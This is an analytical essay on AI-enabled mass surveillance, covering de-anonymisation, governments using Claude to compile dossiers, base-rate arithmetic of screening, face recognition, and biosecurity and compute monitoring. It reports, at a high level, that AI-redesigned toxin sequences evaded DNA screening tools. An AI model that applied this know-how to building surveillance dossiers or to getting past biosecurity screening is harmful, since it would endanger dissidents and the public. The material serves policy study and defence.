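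Two other experiments also linked anonymous data to the people behind it. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave AI agents a version of the classic task of putting names to anonymous Netflix ratings. With the least information, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examined services that hide a user's identity from the company running a chatbot. The researchers could link at least one conversation to its author for 50–75% of users in one dataset and about 10% in another. Software that rewrote the messages to disguise the author made almost no difference. However, the researchers accepted a false match rate of 10%, which would be far too high for searching a whole population.

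### From records to dossiers and rankings

Once the records are linked, someone has to read them, and for a long time nobody could keep up. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls that after Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's mass data collection in 2013, Congress asked the agency for successes, and it could point only to an $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball, who worked on the Snowden reporting, says the agency wanted to "collect it all" but could not analyse all the data it gathered. The data may also have contained few plots, in which case faster reading would not have helped.

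Language models make it easier to analyze records in two ways. An analyst can name a person and ask for a dossier of everything the records contain about them, or name a trait and ask for a ranking of everyone who might have it. Just Security gives the example of asking who in a dataset is likely to take part in a protest against ICE.

The best documentation of governments doing this comes from the surveillance cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. The company investigated these cases between January and July of that year. It could see what its customers typed and what Claude produced, but it drew its own conclusions about who those customers worked for, and outsiders cannot check most of them. Anthropic selected cases it found notable or novel, so they do not show how common such work is.

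One consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude as what Anthropic calls the "primary engineering workforce" for Lakana 360, a surveillance platform in Mali. The platform can produce a dossier on any phone number, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings from records. A different language model, running on the service's own computers, writes the dossiers, and Claude did not read the intercepted messages. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform was already in use and did not depend on the account. Anthropic does not report how many dossiers the service has produced or how accurate they are.

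Anthropic believes that a group of accounts belonged to an intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government, which compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, members of Falun Gong and the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church. The operator gave Claude sources in several languages and had it fill in Chinese templates. Each template had a section for scandals and other "grab handles", meaning facts that officials could use to pressure the person. In the opening summary of its report, Anthropic claims that many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office, which produced thousands of investigations a month. But the detailed case study describes only one operator doing the work of a team, on what was "likely" a religious-affairs desk, and gives no earlier staff numbers.

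Two Iranian units used Claude for both kinds of work. One analysed the connections between accounts in a set of 155,216 tweets and named 39 accounts as opposition and diaspora accounts. Anthropic does not say whether these really belonged to opponents of the government. The unit also claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. The other unit, based in Qom, relied on Claude for its engineering and built the prayer-times extension. Both units fed a case-management system called Arman, where a person's file held their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, next to a tab labelled "action". Anthropic has high confidence that the units belonged to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security apparatus.

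An operator searching for Uyghurs in Syria spoke no Arabic, but used Claude instead of translators to write to possible informants in Syrian dialect and to translate their replies as they arrived. Claude also sorted the extracted conversations into profiles of people who might be open to recruitment because they were short of money or separated from their families. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

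In the clearest case of automated ranking, a person whom Anthropic connects with S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a private surveillance vendor, gave Claude social media posts from Iran and the Persian Gulf in batches of about 25. For each author, Claude returned a location, a demographic group and a political leaning, with a confidence rating. The system was still at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that the later stages of the company's surveillance had reached real targets. The link to S2T has some outside support, because the platform's functions closely match those in a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in 2023.

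In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases fit this description, since governments were watching Uyghurs, Tibetans and Iranian dissidents long before language models existed. But a lower cost per person also allows an agency to monitor people it considers less important, and the Chinese desk's files included private citizens as well as cardinals.

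### How US immigration enforcement combines its data

ICE draws on nearly every source described so far. 404 Media's *ICE to Buy Tool that Tracks Locations* reports that the agency bought access to billions of location points a day from hundreds of millions of phones, after previously saying it had stopped using such data. The earlier programme closed in 2023 after the inspector general of ICE's parent department found the purchases illegal, according to Senator Van Hollen's office. ICE preferred the new product to competing ones because it could search locations and social media together. The social media part, Tangles, connects a person's posts, photographs and location history with those of friends and family, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group quoted by Common Dreams.

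ICE wants to combine many more kinds of data. In September 2026 it set up a $125 million agreement for data and analysis, and it ordered about $27.65 million of services within roughly two months, according to Biometric Update's *ICE commits more than $21M to Thomson Reuters intelligence and surveillance services*. The planning documents ask for vehicle location histories, advertising data, social media activity, financial information and communications records, along with data scientists to build predictive models. The documents describe what ICE wanted to buy, but they do not prove that it has a working system with all these parts.

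Officers already use ELITE, a Palantir platform that combines information from several sources to help them find people. Court records show that they used it in Oregon alongside number-plate searches and a face-recognition app. It is unclear whether the plate histories that ICE buys go directly into ELITE.

The same doubt applies to voter records. By May 2026, ICE's technical laboratory had received about 50.6 million of them from the Justice Department and 48.4 million from other sources, and was combining them with other information to identify "high-value targets". Biometric Update's *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* found that staff had prepared some of the data for possible transfer to ELITE. Palantir denies that ELITE ever incorporated voter rolls, and the released records do not show that it did. The released records also contain no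 total for convictions, so they do not show whether processing tens of millions of voters' records caught anyone.

Labour still limits what ICE can do with this data. ICE had selected 26,563 records for further screening from a separate set of citizenship-agency records, but had processed only 2,290 of them by 1 June. The agency sends tens of thousands of names to private contractors, who use AI and commercial databases to locate people, according to an analysis reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It also plans to hire about 142 human analysts through a contractor. A former ICE official quoted in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) said field offices were "drowning in leads and data".

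### What it costs to read a population

The price of reading has fallen so far that, by a rough calculation, a language model could read a transcript of everything a person says in a year for about 77 cents. This assumes that the person speaks 16,000 words a day and that the model costs $0.10 per million tokens, a price at the cheap end of the market. Tokens are the fragments of text that models process, and they average about three-quarters of an English word. A day's speech therefore comes to roughly 21,000 tokens, which would cost about a fifth of a cent to read.

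A human listener would need about 107 minutes to hear the same day's speech at 150 words a minute. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, that would cost about $27 a day, or $9,700 a year. The model is more than 12,000 times cheaper, and would still be over 1,200 times cheaper at ten times the price. For 25 million people, the number of SIM cards on Mali's networks, the model would cost about $19 million a year. Human listeners would cost $243 billion a year, and about 5.6 million of them would have to work eight hours every day.

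The 77 cents leaves out several expenses. Somebody has to record the speech, and people do most of their talking away from the phone. Software also has to transcribe it. If transcription costs four cents per hour of speech, it adds about $26 per person per year, over 30 times the cost of reading. Text messages don't need transcription, so they are the cheapest to monitor. Reading also costs more in many languages other than English because they need more tokens per word.

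Checking the results by hand costs even more. If the model flagged one person-day in every thousand and a human listened to each flagged day in full, covering 25 million people would take about 5,600 listeners a day. Their wages would come to about $243 million a year, nearly 13 times the cost of the model's reading.

Continuous video is far more expensive because a model has to process every picture, even if nothing happens in it. Speech produces three or four tokens a second, and silence produces none. If a model looks at one picture per second and each picture takes 250 tokens, sixteen waking hours of video take 14.4 million tokens, nearly 700 times the day's speech. At the same price, this costs $1.44 a day, or about $526 a year per camera, almost four times the $140 that Bostrom allowed per person for his entire system. Looking at one picture every ten seconds would reduce the cost to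 $53 a year, but the model could miss the brief hand movements that his system was supposed to notice.

Operators can avoid most of this expense if they know in advance what they are looking for. Number-plate and face-recognition systems need only a small specialised program, and the short codes they produce cost almost nothing to send and search. But neither system can identify what a person is doing with their hands in a kitchen or a laboratory. For that, a general model would have to analyse all the video, or a cheaper program would have to select which parts it analyses.

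## Picking out the rare person who plans mass killing

AI surveillance can prevent a massacre only if the software can tell the few people who plan one from the billions who do not. Two numbers describe how well it does this: its sensitivity, which is the share of dangerous people it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless people it flags. An officer who receives an alert needs to know the chance that the flagged person is dangerous. That chance depends on both numbers and on the base rate, which is the share of dangerous people in the population.

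### The arithmetic of a rare crime

Bayes' rule combines the three numbers. If p is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

P(dangerous, given a flag) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The fraction divides the share of the population that is dangerous and sets off the system by the share that sets it off at all, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose a system screens 8 billion people and one in a million is dangerous, the low end of Bostrom's guess for the apocalyptic residual. That makes 8,000 dangerous people. With a sensitivity of 99%, the system flags 7,920 of them and misses 80. Even with a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, it also flags about 8 million of the 7,999,992,000 people who are innocent. A flagged person therefore has about a 1 in 1,011 chance of being dangerous. That is about 990 times the chance before screening, but it is still low because dangerous people are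 so rare.

The 80 missed plotters might be too few to devastate civilisation with bombs, but far fewer could do it with a contagious pathogen.

Bostrom imagines a tolerance of a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter, which in this example would allow 792,000 innocent prisoners. That requires a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, a tenth of the rate in the example. If only one person in 100 million were dangerous, the rate would have to be about one in a million.

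All this describes a single screening, but a system that watches continuously judges everyone again every day. At a daily false-positive rate of 0.1%, an innocent person has about a 69% chance (0.999^365) of going a year without being flagged. The other 31% of innocent people, or 2.4 billion, would be flagged at least once.

| False-positive rate | Innocent people flagged in one screening | Innocent people flagged per plotter flagged | Innocent people flagged at least once in a year of daily screening |
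|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,010 | 2.4 billion |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 101 | 287 million |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 10 | 29 million |

The last column assumes that errors on different days are independent. But a chemistry teacher or a crime novelist might trigger the system every week while their neighbours never do, so fewer people would face false alarms, and each of them would face more. The total number of alerts would stay the same. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, officers would receive 8 million false alerts a day, and if each took an hour to dismiss, this would require a million people working eight-hour shifts. Repeated screening gives the system more chances to catch a plotter it has missed, but it won't catch one who never does anything suspicious within its view.

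### Acting on a low probability

A low probability is not in itself a reason to ignore an alert. Airports search every bag although almost none of them contains a bomb, because a search is cheap and a bomb is terrible. The general rule is to intervene if

p × L > C

where p is now the probability that the flagged person will attack, L is the loss that the intervention would prevent, and C is its cost, including the harm to someone who is probably innocent. If an attacker could kill a million people, a one-in-1,011 chance of an attack amounts to about 990 expected deaths. Almost anything the police might do to one suspect would cost less than that.

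Bostrom mentions that frightened states might try extreme measures, such as locking up anyone whom a set of unreliable indicators gave more than a 1% probability of attempting to destroy a city. That threshold is close to the one implied by accepting a hundred innocent prisoners per plotter, which is a probability of one in 101.

The rule is flawed because a large enough loss justifies intervening against anybody. In the worked example, the system clears almost 8 billion people, including 80 plotters, so a cleared person still has about one chance in 100 million of being dangerous. If one attacker could kill a billion people, every cleared person would represent ten expected deaths, and the rule would justify locking them up too. Anyone using the rule therefore has to compare interventions with each other, and not only with doing nothing. They must also count the harm done by the whole policy,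 since a state that can imprison 8 million people on suspicion is itself dangerous. The value of p is only as accurate as the guess about the base rate. If one person in 100 million is dangerous instead of one in a million, a flagged person's chance of being dangerous is one in 101,000.

The argument is much stronger when a flag leads to a simple check instead of imprisonment. Bostrom suggests in a note that a milder policy could merely bar weak suspects from the equipment and materials they would need. Investigators could also run a second check. Suppose it clears 99% of the innocent people and mistakenly clears 5% of the plotters. That leaves 80,000 innocent people and 7,524 plotters, or fewer than eleven innocent people for each plotter, well within the tolerance that Bostrom imagines. But the system now misses 476 plotters instead of 80.

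A second check works only if it uses different evidence. A reviewer who rereads the message that the software misclassified may well make the same mistake.

### What bulk phone records found

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) checked the US government's claims for one mass surveillance programme against classified files. The National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies, but not the content of the calls. An analyst started with a number that an authorised official had reasonable grounds to associate with terrorism, retrieved the numbers in contact with it, and could then follow the chain of contacts two steps further.

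After Snowden's disclosures, the intelligence agencies compiled 54 counterterrorism successes, 12 of which involved these phone records. The board examined what the records had contributed to those 12 and whether a narrower request to a phone company could have done the same. Some cases fit more than one category. In seven, the records added or confirmed details about people already under suspicion, but the FBI had nearly always obtained the same information by other means. In five, they helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. In four, they gave investigators quick leads in an urgent case. They arguably identified one unknown suspect, the al-Shabab donor, who was not planning an attack. The board found no case in which the records directly contributed to discovering or disrupting a plot.

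Officials had often cited the 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was already monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when a stranger in the United States wrote to him, urgently asking for advice about explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, and over 100 agents from its Denver office alone worked on the case. The bulk phone records provided a new phone number for an accomplice whom the FBI had already connected with the plot. In another case, the NSA was monitoring an extremist in Yemen and found he was in contact with a man in Kansas City, who led the FBI to an early plan to attack the New York Stock Exchange. Targeted surveillance of someone already known to be dangerous exposed both plots. No police force could give 8 million flagged people even a thousandth of the attention that Zazi received.

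The finding is strong evidence against that programme and weaker evidence against screening everyone with a language model. The NSA programme searched outward from known suspects, so it had little chance of noticing a lone attacker with no links to them, and it did not collect the content of communications. The board also accepted that intelligence can be useful without providing the decisive clue. But its review is a good reason to distrust an agency's own list of successes until someone has examined what would have happened without the surveillance.

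### Face recognition on British streets

Police face recognition seems at first to contradict the arithmetic. London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests with live face recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, according to its report *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The force scanned more than three million faces and put its false alert rate at 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Of the ten people falsely flagged, officers did not stop four and spoke briefly to the other six, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. These flags therefore led to a brief check at most. Eight of the ten people were from black ethnic backgrounds, but the force says this imbalance is not statistically significant in so small a sample.

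Recognising the faces of people the police are already looking for is much easier than finding a future killer, because the software doesn't have to identify anyone's intentions. Somebody planning a first crime is probably not on any list. Wanted people are also fairly common. SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives about three arrests for every 10,000 faces scanned in 2025, which is 300 times the base rate in the worked example.

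The same technology looks much worse where the police find fewer wanted people. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning over 500,000 faces. They got one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. After scanning about 330,000 faces, the trial had produced no correct alerts, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Every alert up to then was wrong, even though the false-positive rate was tiny.

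These results are of little use for judging sensitivity, because there is no record when a wanted man walks past unrecognised. Testers can measure sensitivity only if they know who passed the camera. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* describes two evaluations of the software that Essex Police use. The National Physical Laboratory found that it identified 89% of the people on a watchlist of 18,000 images, with a false-positive rate of 0.017%. Cambridge University found that it identified just over half with the matching threshold set at 55.

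At the laboratory's false-positive rate, the 353,000 faces that Essex has scanned since resuming would produce about 60 false matches. The supplier reports none among 173 alerts. The police may have used a stricter threshold than the laboratory did. If so, they probably also missed more of the people they were looking for. British guidance accepts a false-positive rate of about one in 1,000, which is higher than either of these rates and is the rate that produced 8 million innocent suspects in the worked example.

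Arrest totals are also a poor guide to what the software achieved. Suffolk's police reported four arrests from three operations, but two came from a deployment in which the system raised no alerts, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from live face recognition. A report from the police inspectorate suggests that forces do not collect the data needed to judge how well face recognition works in investigations.

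A human check does not always stop a false match from doing harm, because a person comparing two similar faces can easily repeat the computer's error. In January 2026, police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, and held him for nearly ten hours after a search of stored images wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect. Officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest.

### Forecasting violence in Chicago

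Prevention requires forecasting who will become violent, whereas a watchlist of wanted people is based on past acts. In a 2013 pilot, Chicago police used a program to rank residents by their risk of involvement in gun violence, and commanders received a list of 426 names for preventive action. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot by matching people on the list with similar people who were not on it.

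Being on the list did not change a person's chance of being the victim of a shooting or homicide, and the researchers found no effect on the number of homicides in the city. Police did arrest people on the list for shootings more often than the comparison group, possibly because some officers used the list to look for suspects in shootings that had already happened.

The study tested the whole programme, not just the ranking, so the forecast may have been good but not helped because commanders did not know what to do with it. Even so, the police had chosen a comparatively easy problem, because Chicago has hundreds of homicides a year to learn from and the people most at risk often know one another.

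### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Chatbot companies already scan private conversations for signs of violence. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia, and then committed suicide. Police said the first victims were the attacker's mother and stepbrother. The others were a teaching assistant and five pupils at the local school.

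OpenAI's automated review system flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account over descriptions of gun violence in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The company banned the account and told nobody outside. It later explained that it refers users to the police only if there is "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that it had seen no credible or imminent planning. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) also reports that OpenAI said it does not use a lower threshold because unannounced police visits can distress account holders and referrals raise privacy concerns.

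So the software worked, and the decision that followed depended on the threshold. OpenAI's stated reason was C in the intervention rule, the cost of sending police to people who are mostly harmless. Whether it set the threshold correctly depends on how many other users wrote similar things and hurt nobody, which is easy to overlook in hindsight. Suppose there were a thousand of them for every killer. If a visit always prevented the attack, the police would make about 125 visits for each of the eight lives saved. If it worked one time in ten, they would make 1,250 visits per life saved. Many people would accept either figure if the visits were quiet conversations at the door, but few would if they were armed raids.

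A call from OpenAI might also have changed nothing, because police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns. Other warning signs were spread across the internet, including a simulated shopping mall massacre built on the gaming platform Roblox and posts attributed to the attacker on a gore website.

Someone who saw all of these signs together would have had more reason to worry than any one company did. By Bayes' rule, if each of three signs is a hundred times as common among future killers as among other people, and the signs are independent, together they raise odds of one in a million to even odds. These signs were not independent, since a person fascinated by shootings may well produce all three and never hurt anyone, so combining them would raise the odds much less. It would also mean linking everyone's chats, games and police contacts.

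The attacker evaded the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had published the attacker's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relays an allegation that violent conversations with the chatbot went on in the months before the attack.

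In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, focus on the most dangerous offenders, strengthen its rules for contacting police, and set up a direct point of contact with Canadian law enforcement. According to Castanet, the letter still referred to conversations that cross into "an imminent and credible risk", so OpenAI promised to apply its standard better but did not clearly lower it.

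Whether even these changes happened is disputed. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, the company never delivered the reforms it promised. The Canadian government said in September 2026 that further reporting on the conversations raised "serious questions" about OpenAI.

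### Too few examples, and attackers who learn

Developers usually train a detection system on past cases, but there are very few cases of mass killing. The shortage is an even bigger problem for testing. To be 95% confident that a system catches at least 99% of plotters, testers would need about 300 known plotters, and the system would have to flag every one. There have been far fewer than 300 independent attempts to kill millions of people. False positives are easier to measure because harmless people are plentiful. If a system flagged none of 30,000 harmless people, that would suggest a false positive rate below 0.01%, provided the sample included enough people who might look suspicious, such as novelists, chemists and angry teenagers.

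Language models can work from an analyst's description of a suspicious conversation and far fewer training examples, but nobody can know how many real plotters that description would miss. Developers could use data from more common crimes, such as school shootings, but a system trained on those might look for an obsession with earlier killers, which a microbiologist quietly preparing an epidemic might not have.

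Unlike tumours and most other things that people screen for, plotters can also change their behaviour. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board observed that America's enemies constantly try to understand its capabilities to avoid detection. If half of the plotters in the worked example learned to stay out of sight, the system would catch about 3,960 and miss 4,040, but it would still flag 8 million innocent people, because they would have no reason to change. The plotters who escaped would tend to be more careful, and perhaps more capable, than those who were caught.

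Visible surveillance can sometimes scare people off. Zazi and his associates abandoned their plan after he learned that the authorities were watching him. But the prospect of capture would not stop everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

Universal monitoring would make hiding harder because attempts to hide would stand out. Mali's Lakana 360 platform already flags people who use encryption. But most people who encrypt their messages or cover a camera have innocent reasons, so treating concealment as a sign of guilt would raise the false-positive rate. It would also miss a plotter who lives an ordinary life in full view and keeps the plan in his head until he has to buy or make something.

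## Monitoring materials, laboratories and computing instead of people

Even a plotter who keeps his plan in his head must obtain materials, equipment or computing power. If only a few suppliers can provide them, the authorities could monitor those suppliers instead of everyone. Bostrom thinks such measures can give partial protection against a limited set of dangers. For example, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

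### Screening orders for DNA

A customer submits a DNA sequence, and a synthesis company builds the DNA and ships it. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, the pieces have grown longer over the past few decades, and researchers can now join them into genes or even the whole genomes of bacteria and viruses. In principle, someone could therefore make a dangerous virus without obtaining a sample of it.

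A company that screens its orders first uses software to compare each sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software also compares the proteins the DNA would produce, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If the resemblance is close enough, the software flags the order. Gammack, who works for a synthesis company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that employees then look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A vaccine laboratory with a good reason for its order can still get the DNA, after a delay.

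The software flags harmless sequences that come from a regulated organism and misses dangerous ones that don't resemble anything in the database, according to *Beyond sequence similarity*. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that when researchers tested BLAST, the leading comparison program, an average of 34% of its results wrongly indicated a similarity to a pathogen or toxin.

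The customer checks can fail too. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which 36 of 38 providers shipped genetic material from a dangerous virus to a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. These included 12 of the 13 tested members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body with a common screening protocol.

### What happened when AI redesigned the sequences

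Protein design programs can suggest a different sequence for a protein that may still do the same job, which is a problem for screening software that looks for resemblance. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues redesigned the toxin ricin this way and sent the sequences to four synthesis companies. Nearly all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

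*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale with open-source software. The screening tools missed thousands of the redesigned sequences. After the team worked with the toolmakers on a fix, the tools flagged 97%.

About 3% of the redesigned sequences still escaped the updated tools, but these may not have worked as toxins, because the researchers had only predicted by computer which designs were likely to work. A later laboratory test with harmless proteins suggested that the design programs may not yet be good enough to produce a sequence that both works and escapes the tools.

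*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the patched tools on a harder task, recognising short fragments made by cutting 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 pieces. Two of the tools still worked well on pieces of about 50 nucleotides (DNA letters). A third missed too many dangerous pieces and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, although alternative versions of both did better. On 50-nucleotide pieces, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

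The same researchers expect detection to get worse as design software improves, because the tools check for resemblance to known sequences and cannot determine an unfamiliar sequence's function. Developers have started building tools that predict function or take account of a customer's other orders, but none is ready for use.

### The rules in late 2026

Gammack calls the voluntary arrangement "largely an honor system". A company that skips the checks saves money and may win orders away from one that does them. In 2024 the White House required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screen orders, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR). But suppliers certified their own compliance, and a 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

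The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a verified tool, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verifies the tools, maintains the list of dangerous sequences and will test suppliers with simulated attacks. Operators of the tools will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

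A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It applies only in the United States and does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NIST may not have the money to do its part. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, quoted by 王, says there are also many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

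A Senate bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require nucleic acid synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. American law cannot bind foreign companies that sell only in their own countries.

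It matters whether suppliers report suspicious orders or merely refuse them, because a refused attacker can try another company. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the targets of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, which aims for over 80% of companies to screen by 2030 and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80% screen, and that 90% of those would catch a particular order. An attacker who chose a company at random would succeed 28% of the time. If companies only refused him, his chance of success within three attempts would be about 63%. If the first refusal led to his arrest, it would stay at 28%.

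### Vetting laboratories and their staff

DNA screening does not stop a scientist who already has the pathogen, so governments license laboratories and check the people who work in them. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register, name everyone who will have access, keep an inventory and admit inspectors. The FBI checks each person against criminal and other records and rejects those in categories set by law, such as fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess whether its staff are suitable, and keep doing so after hiring them.

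A background check can find past trouble, but a first-time attacker may have none. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider whose job gave him a legitimate reason to handle the bacterium.

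Licensing also fails if a laboratory never applies for a licence. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that unlicensed laboratories in the United States have operated until someone discovered them by accident. Official laboratories make mistakes as well. For years, the Defense Department shipped live anthrax to laboratories in several states and abroad. Border agents can seize suspicious biological material, but they have no standard procedure for identifying it.

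A US policy of July 2026 tries to control which experiments take place. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said the policy treats some research as too risky to pursue, including dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. The policy holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk work, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). This could stop a careless project, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to report their work.

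Under the November policy, new benchtop synthesisers may run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised, apart from limited offline use under NIST-approved conditions. The policy does not cover machines already in laboratories, though it encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back. Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

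### Tracking chips and training runs

Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and only a few firms can make the best of these chips. Governments could therefore monitor chip sales, rentals of computing power, or the training itself. The aim would be to detect anyone building an AI system that could cause a catastrophe or help others cause one.

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Officials consider the buyer, the destination and the stated use. Smugglers evade the rule by buying through companies in other countries. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024.

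The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have some means of verifying their location. One way is for a trusted server to send the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, provided nobody has copied its secret key. The test does not show what the chip is computing.

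People who cannot buy chips can rent them over the internet. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to rented computing. A customer could still hide behind a front company or divide the work among several providers.

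The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, a developer would need about 2,900 chips running for 100 days to reach the threshold. A data centre of that size is expensive and uses several megawatts of electricity, so it would be much harder to hide than a biology experiment.

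Notification depends on the developer's honesty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six largely independent ways for rival states to check each other's claims. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test most of the technology.

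Aaron Scher and colleagues go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At the rate assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach that limit.

These measures would reveal little about a person who misuses a finished model. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and anyone can download an open one. The researchers who redesigned toxins used open-source software, so officials who watched only large training runs would have missed their work. Developers also keep getting the same performance from less computing, so over time they can train more capable models without crossing a fixed computing threshold.

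### How this compares with watching everyone

| System | Who comes under watch | What the watchers learn | Threats covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Customers of synthesis companies | What they order, who they are and why they want it | Attacks that need synthetic DNA |
| Laboratory vetting | Staff of registered laboratories | Criminal and other personal records, and sometimes conduct at work | Theft or misuse of listed pathogens |
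| Chip and training-run monitoring | Chip buyers, cloud customers and AI developers | Location and use of chips, and some trade secrets | Dangerous AI systems that need large-scale training |
| Population-wide monitoring | Everybody | Potentially everything they say and do | Any plot that leaves visible signs |

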